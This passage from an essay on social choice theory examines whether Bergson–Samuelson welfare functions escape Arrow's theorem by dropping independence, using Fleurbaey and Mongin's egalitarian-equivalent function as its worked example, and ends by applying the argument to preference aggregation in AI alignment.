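That is consistent only if no chocolate can be wasted. Suppose we add the state (49, 49), where two chocolates are thrown away. If (100, 0) is equal to (50, 50), then by neutrality it is also equal to (49, 49), because person 1 prefers (100, 0) to either of them and person 2 prefers either of them to (100, 0). Transitivity then makes (50, 50) equal to (49, 49), although both people prefer (50, 50). These three states have the pattern used in the two-person proof, so an observer who keeps neutrality and the Pareto principle has to side with one of the two people throughout. Even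 without waste, the reply has a serious drawback, since it forbids the observer from preferring an equal division to one that leaves a person with nothing.

Their other reply is that majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that only counts how many people prefer each of two options. People use such procedures for very important decisions, so, they argue, neutrality cannot be absurd. This is a fair point about voting, where we do not want the rules to favour a candidate by name. But that only requires the result to change accordingly when candidates exchange names, and counting points for first, second and third places also meets this requirement. On the a, b, c profile, counting points gives a, c, b, which violates neutrality in the stronger sense that the theorem needs.

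Majority voting is also a poor guide to distribution. If three people who each want as many chocolates as possible vote on how to divide 100, a division of 34, 33 and 33 loses to one of 0, 50 and 50 by two votes to one. A welfare economist who objects to that outcome is objecting to who gets how much, which neutrality requires the observer to ignore.

Kemp and Ng changed their position after the chocolates example. In *More on Social Welfare Functions* (1977), they no longer called neutrality reasonable and said they did not call it unreasonable either. They now maintained only that it expressed the requirement that nothing but individual orderings should count.

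## Whether a fixed welfare function escapes, 1977 to today

### Relabelling utilities while W stays fixed

If neutrality just means that only individual orderings should count, Samuelson's example of a box of chocolates would not refute it. Parks's conclusion would stand, and a Bergson–Samuelson function would have to compare utilities or be dictatorial. This view soon became standard. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote a 1980 textbook in which Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer wrote that it was "not very useful" to talk about Bergson–Samuelson functions defined over ordinal utilities.

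In 1982 Kemp and Ng published what they called the missing proof. They derived neutrality from "Individualism" and "Ordinalism", two principles that Bergson and Samuelson professed. But Kemp and Ng's version of individualism included both Pareto indifference, which Bergson and Samuelson accepted, and a form of independence. Kemp and Ng defended the independence condition only by calling it "extremely reasonable", so their proof assumed something that their opponents did not have to accept.

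Parks had given a shorter argument. He wrote the welfare function as W(U₁, ..., Uₙ) and required W to rank any two lists of utility numbers the same way after any order-preserving relabelling of each person's numbers. Suppose W ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), which favours person 1. If person 1's 0 and 1 are relabelled as 3 and 4, and person 2's as 2 and 8, W must rank (4, 2) above (3, 8). Other relabellings produce every other case in which person 1 gains and person 2 loses, so person 1's preference decides every disagreement.

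Fleurbaey and Mongin locate the mistake in the words "the same W". When Bergson or Samuelson relabelled utilities, they also changed W to keep the ranking of social states fixed, whereas Parks changed the utility numbers but kept W. Under his axiom, (4, 2) and (3, 8) must rank in the same order as (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if they describe completely different states. This requirement is neutrality, which Parks had built into his definition of doing without interpersonal comparisons.

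Kevin Roberts made the same assumption in 1980. Sen had come closer in 1977, when he asked whether W applies to utility numbers or to whole utility functions. He thought that impossibility would follow if W applied to numbers, but he did not consider that such a W could still change from one set of utility functions to another.

### The two halves of independence

Parks's dilemma also assumed that comparing utilities is the only way to avoid a dictator. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that there is another way by splitting Arrow's independence condition into two demands:

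- Ordinal non-comparability: relabelling anyone's utilities, without changing their order, leaves the social ranking unchanged.
- Utility independence: if everyone's utility numbers for x and y are the same in two profiles, society ranks x against y the same way in both.

The second demand is that the social ranking of a pair depend only on people's utilities for that pair, whatever the numbers mean. Together, the two demands are equivalent to independence. Suppose person 1 gives x and y the utilities 5 and 3 in one profile, and 10 and 1 in another. An increasing relabelling can turn 5 into 10 and 3 into 1. If everyone ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, we can relabel each person's utilities in the first profile so that the numbers for x and y match those in the other. By the first demand, the relabelling does not affect the social ranking. By the second, society must now rank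 x and y as it does in the other profile.

An observer can therefore give up either half. A utilitarian who adds up utilities in a common unit gives up the first and keeps the second. Someone who keeps utilities ordinal can give up the second and let other states affect how x ranks against y. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no initial reason to prefer one option to the other, but Bergson and Samuelson define welfare functions ordinally, so they can only give up the second half.

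The split also explains why Kemp and Ng's proof could not work without an extra assumption. With only one profile, ordinal utility implies independence, but independence then imposes no restriction and does not lead to neutrality. Independence and Pareto indifference do imply neutrality when the set of profiles is rich enough, but ordinal utility then no longer implies independence.

A compromise is to let tastes vary only in the ways economists usually assume, for example by assuming that everyone is selfish and prefers more of each good. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, surveyed such restrictions and found that some version of Arrow's theorem typically survives them. For social rankings, the exception is when the options lie along a single line, such as amounts of one public good, and each person has a favourite point and likes options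 less the further they lie from it on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. Dividing several goods among several people does not fit this pattern, so a welfare function that ranks such divisions for many possible tastes usually has to give up independence.

### Comparing bundles instead of utilities

Samuelson first gave an example of a suitable function in 1977, thirty years after the *Foundations*. For two people and two goods, he drew each person's indifference curves, which join bundles the person likes equally. He then picked one point on each curve and compared those points. He only sketched the function, but Fleurbaey and Mongin supply a formula for a similar one. They build on Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, who in 1978 called an allocation egalitarian-equivalent if some single bundle, given to everyone, would leave each person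 as satisfied as the allocation does.

Let Ω be the total stock of goods and xᵢ person i's share. Person i's score is the largest fraction of Ω that the person finds no better than xᵢ:

sᵢ(x) = the largest λ for which i likes xᵢ at least as much as λΩ.

The function ranks allocations by the lowest score, so E\*(x) is the smallest of s₁(x), ..., sₙ(x).

Suppose two people share 12 units of bread and 12 of wine. Person 1 likes a balance of the two, and her utility is the square root of their product. Person 2 cares only about the total number of units. In allocation p, person 1 has 2 bread and 11 wine, and person 2 has 10 bread and 1 wine. Allocation q moves one unit of wine from person 1 to person 2, so person 1 has (2, 10) and person 2 has (10, 2).

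A fraction λ of the stock contains 12λ of each good, which gives person 1 a utility of 12λ and person 2 a utility of 24λ. In p, person 1's score is therefore √22/12, or 0.391, and person 2's is 11/24, or 0.458. The table also shows what happens if person 1 comes to care only about the sum:

| Person 1's utility | Allocation | Person 1's score | Person 2's score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
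| Square root of the product | p | 0.391 | 0.458 | 0.391 |
| Square root of the product | q | 0.373 | 0.500 | 0.373 |
| Sum | p | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| Sum | q | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At first p wins, and after the change q wins. Independence fails because person 1 still prefers p to q and person 2 still prefers q to p; only preferences involving other bundles have changed. For person 1, 2 bread and 11 wine are only as good as about 4.7 of each when person 1 wants balance, but as good as 6.5 of each when person 1 cares about the sum. This change makes person 2 the worse off of the two in p.

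None of this compares utilities. If we write person 1's original utility as the product instead of its square root, the utility of the bundle in p is 22 instead of 4.69. But the utility of a fraction λ of the stock is now 144λ², so the two are still equal at λ = 0.391, and the score doesn't change. Kemp and Ng objected that Samuelson's example needed more than ordinal information. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, Kemp and Ng had mistaken a measurement of goods for a measurement of utility.

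The function also avoids the single-profile theorem. With person 1's original tastes, it ranks an equal split above an allocation that gives person 1 ten units of each good and person 2 two, because the lowest score is 0.5 in the first and 0.167 in the second. This ranking matches person 2's preference, while the ranking of p and q matched person 1's, so neither is a dictator. Neutrality fails because the function's rankings depend on how much each person has.

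It does require an ethical choice, including the choice of yardstick. Suppose the observer measures everyone's share against the bundle (10, 2) instead of the total stock. With the original tastes, both people score exactly 1 in q, because person 2 has that bundle and person 1 has (2, 10), which person 1 finds equally good. In p, person 1 scores 1.05 and person 2 scores 0.92. The observer now ranks q above p, although nobody's preferences have changed.

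Bergson and Samuelson accepted the need for such choices. Bergson wrote in 1966 of a "rule of equity" that would settle the distribution of income, and Samuelson wrote in 1981 that there was "no avoiding such interpersonal judgments". It is reasonable to claim that a welfare function must compare people or have a dictator, if comparing people includes comparing what they have. But Parks's argument depends on the narrower claim that it must compare people's utilities or have a dictator, which E\* refutes.

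### Whether independence is worth keeping

Giving up independence is a good solution only if the condition was dispensable. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after voters have submitted their rankings. He thought the election should proceed as if that name had never been on the lists. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies that although a dead candidate cannot win, how voters ranked that candidate may still be evidence of how they feel about the others.

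Arrow's bread-and-wine case has more appeal, since it seems odd to give wine-lovers extra bread once all the wine is gone. But Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that ignoring tastes for wine that no longer exists is a much weaker requirement than independence. Independence also excludes information about how people would trade bread for wine when both are available. In the example of p and q, the scores refer to shares of existing goods that each person could receive.

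Kemp and Ng tried a different defence in 1987. They argued that if the presence of a third candidate matters, a full description of the options should include it, and independence then becomes harmless. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that even when two options are completely described, how people rank each of them against a third may also matter, not just people's preferences between the two.

Mayston had given an example of what we can learn from such rankings. Person 1 ranks four states x, z, w, y, and person 2 ranks them w, y, x, z. Person 1 prefers x to y and z to w, while person 2 has the opposite preferences. Suppose an observer ties x with y. Both people prefer x to z and w to y, so w must rank above z. Kemp and Ng thought z and w should tie as well, since the orderings contained the same information about each pair. Mayston disagreed. Person 1 ranks z and w between x and y, so person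 1 has less at stake between z and w than between x and y. Person 2 ranks x and y between w and z, so person 2 has more at stake between z and w. Both facts follow from the orderings alone, so relabelling utilities cannot change them.

Sen warned that a small interval of preference may contain many options, while a large one may contain none. This is a good objection to counting points, where adding similar options can change the result. But Mayston's comparison depends only on one interval containing another, not on how many options there are.

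Pearce goes further and argues that a rational, sympathetic observer must violate independence. The observer knows only people's orderings but cares about how each outcome would feel to them, and many possible sets of feelings fit the same profile. For each possibility s, the observer gives outcome a the value uₛ(a), which also reflects how likely s seems. Given a profile ρ, the observer ranks outcomes by

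V(a | ρ) = the sum of uₛ(a) over every possibility s that fits ρ.

If everyone prefers x to y, x has the higher value in every possibility that fits, so the ranking satisfies the Pareto principle. The method works for every profile, and if the observer treats people alike, there is no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must then violate independence.

This is a strong argument against treating independence as a requirement of rationality. It is weaker for elections, because Pearce follows Arrow in assuming that people report their rankings honestly, and voters may misreport theirs to get a better result.

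The rankings for different profiles can still be connected without independence. In 1979 Pazner proposed that the ranking of x against y should depend only on which states each person finds exactly as good as x and which they find exactly as good as y. E\* satisfies this condition and has no dictator.

### What Arrow and Samuelson came to accept

Arrow and Samuelson, the two main opponents, had taken surprising positions on independence in 1967, in essays for the same volume. Arrow wrote that "the austerity imposed by this condition is stricter than desirable". He thought preferences about unavailable options might even make meaningful comparisons between people possible. Samuelson said that choosing which of Arrow's axioms to reject was like deciding which triplet to put up for adoption, and he would not give up independence.

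Samuelson changed his mind in 1987, writing that third states of the world "force themselves legitimately into our binary choices" and that he and Bergson were reasonably deciding to violate the independence axiom. His supporting example was poor. In it, an observer who is indifferent between giving two people (10, 5) or (5, 10) apples infers that both deserve equal weight, and so is also indifferent between (15, 5) and (5, 15). Fleurbaey and Mongin object that Samuelson gave both people the same utility function, which is meaningless if utilities are ordinal. Also, because apples are the only good and everyone wants more, only one preference profile is possible, so independence cannot fail.

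Arrow had himself conceded in 1983 that there was no problem about whether Bergson–Samuelson functions exist. He wrote that rumours that his theorem had made them "nonexistent or self-contradictory" were "quite confused". He also completed Samuelson's 1977 example by adding people's scores, whereas E\* takes the lowest score. Pearce finds Arrow's 1983 position hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function". The two are compatible if the earlier statement applies only to functions that satisfy independence, a condition Arrow did not require in 1983.

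However, showing that a consistent social ranking exists is only a modest achievement. Mayston described the problem of social choice as an "embarras de richesses", because there are too many consistent rankings to choose from. His own method produced a weighted sum but gave no principle for setting the weights. Suzumura criticises Samuelson's refusal to ask where the ethical ranking comes from, citing the philosopher Hilary Putnam's complaint that a strict division between facts and values works as a "discussion-stopper".

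A government deciding on a tax needs a particular welfare function and a reason to use it. Fleurbaey and Mongin look to theories of fair allocation for both, and Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have applied this approach to income taxation. The ethical assumptions in E\* are at least explicit, so people can argue about them. One might object, for instance, that E\* gives no weight to a gain for anyone except the person with the lowest score.

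### Objectives for AI systems

Arrow's theorem now appears in work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, treat a language model as a multi-profile rule, which assigns probabilities over answers to every preference profile. Standard training learns a single reward score from people's choices between pairs of answers, which in effect ranks answers by points and violates independence. If two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, with two points for first place and one for second, then red beats blue by 7 points to 6. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

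*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also starts from a claim about all such rules, but concludes that there is "no logically coherent way" to define society's best interest that is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. This conclusion does not follow from Arrow's theorem, which excludes only rules that satisfy independence along with the other conditions. For one fixed population, E\* gives a consistent ranking that treats people alike and has no dictator.

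The economists' dispute suggests that a developer who writes one objective for a group with known, fixed preferences can escape Arrow's theorem by supplying the ethical trade-offs, such as a way to score each person's welfare and a rule for combining the scores. But a procedure that derives a new objective whenever users join, leave or change their minds is a multi-profile rule, even if it handles only one profile at a time. If it must produce a full ranking for a wide range of preferences, its designer has to decide which of Arrow's other conditions to give up.
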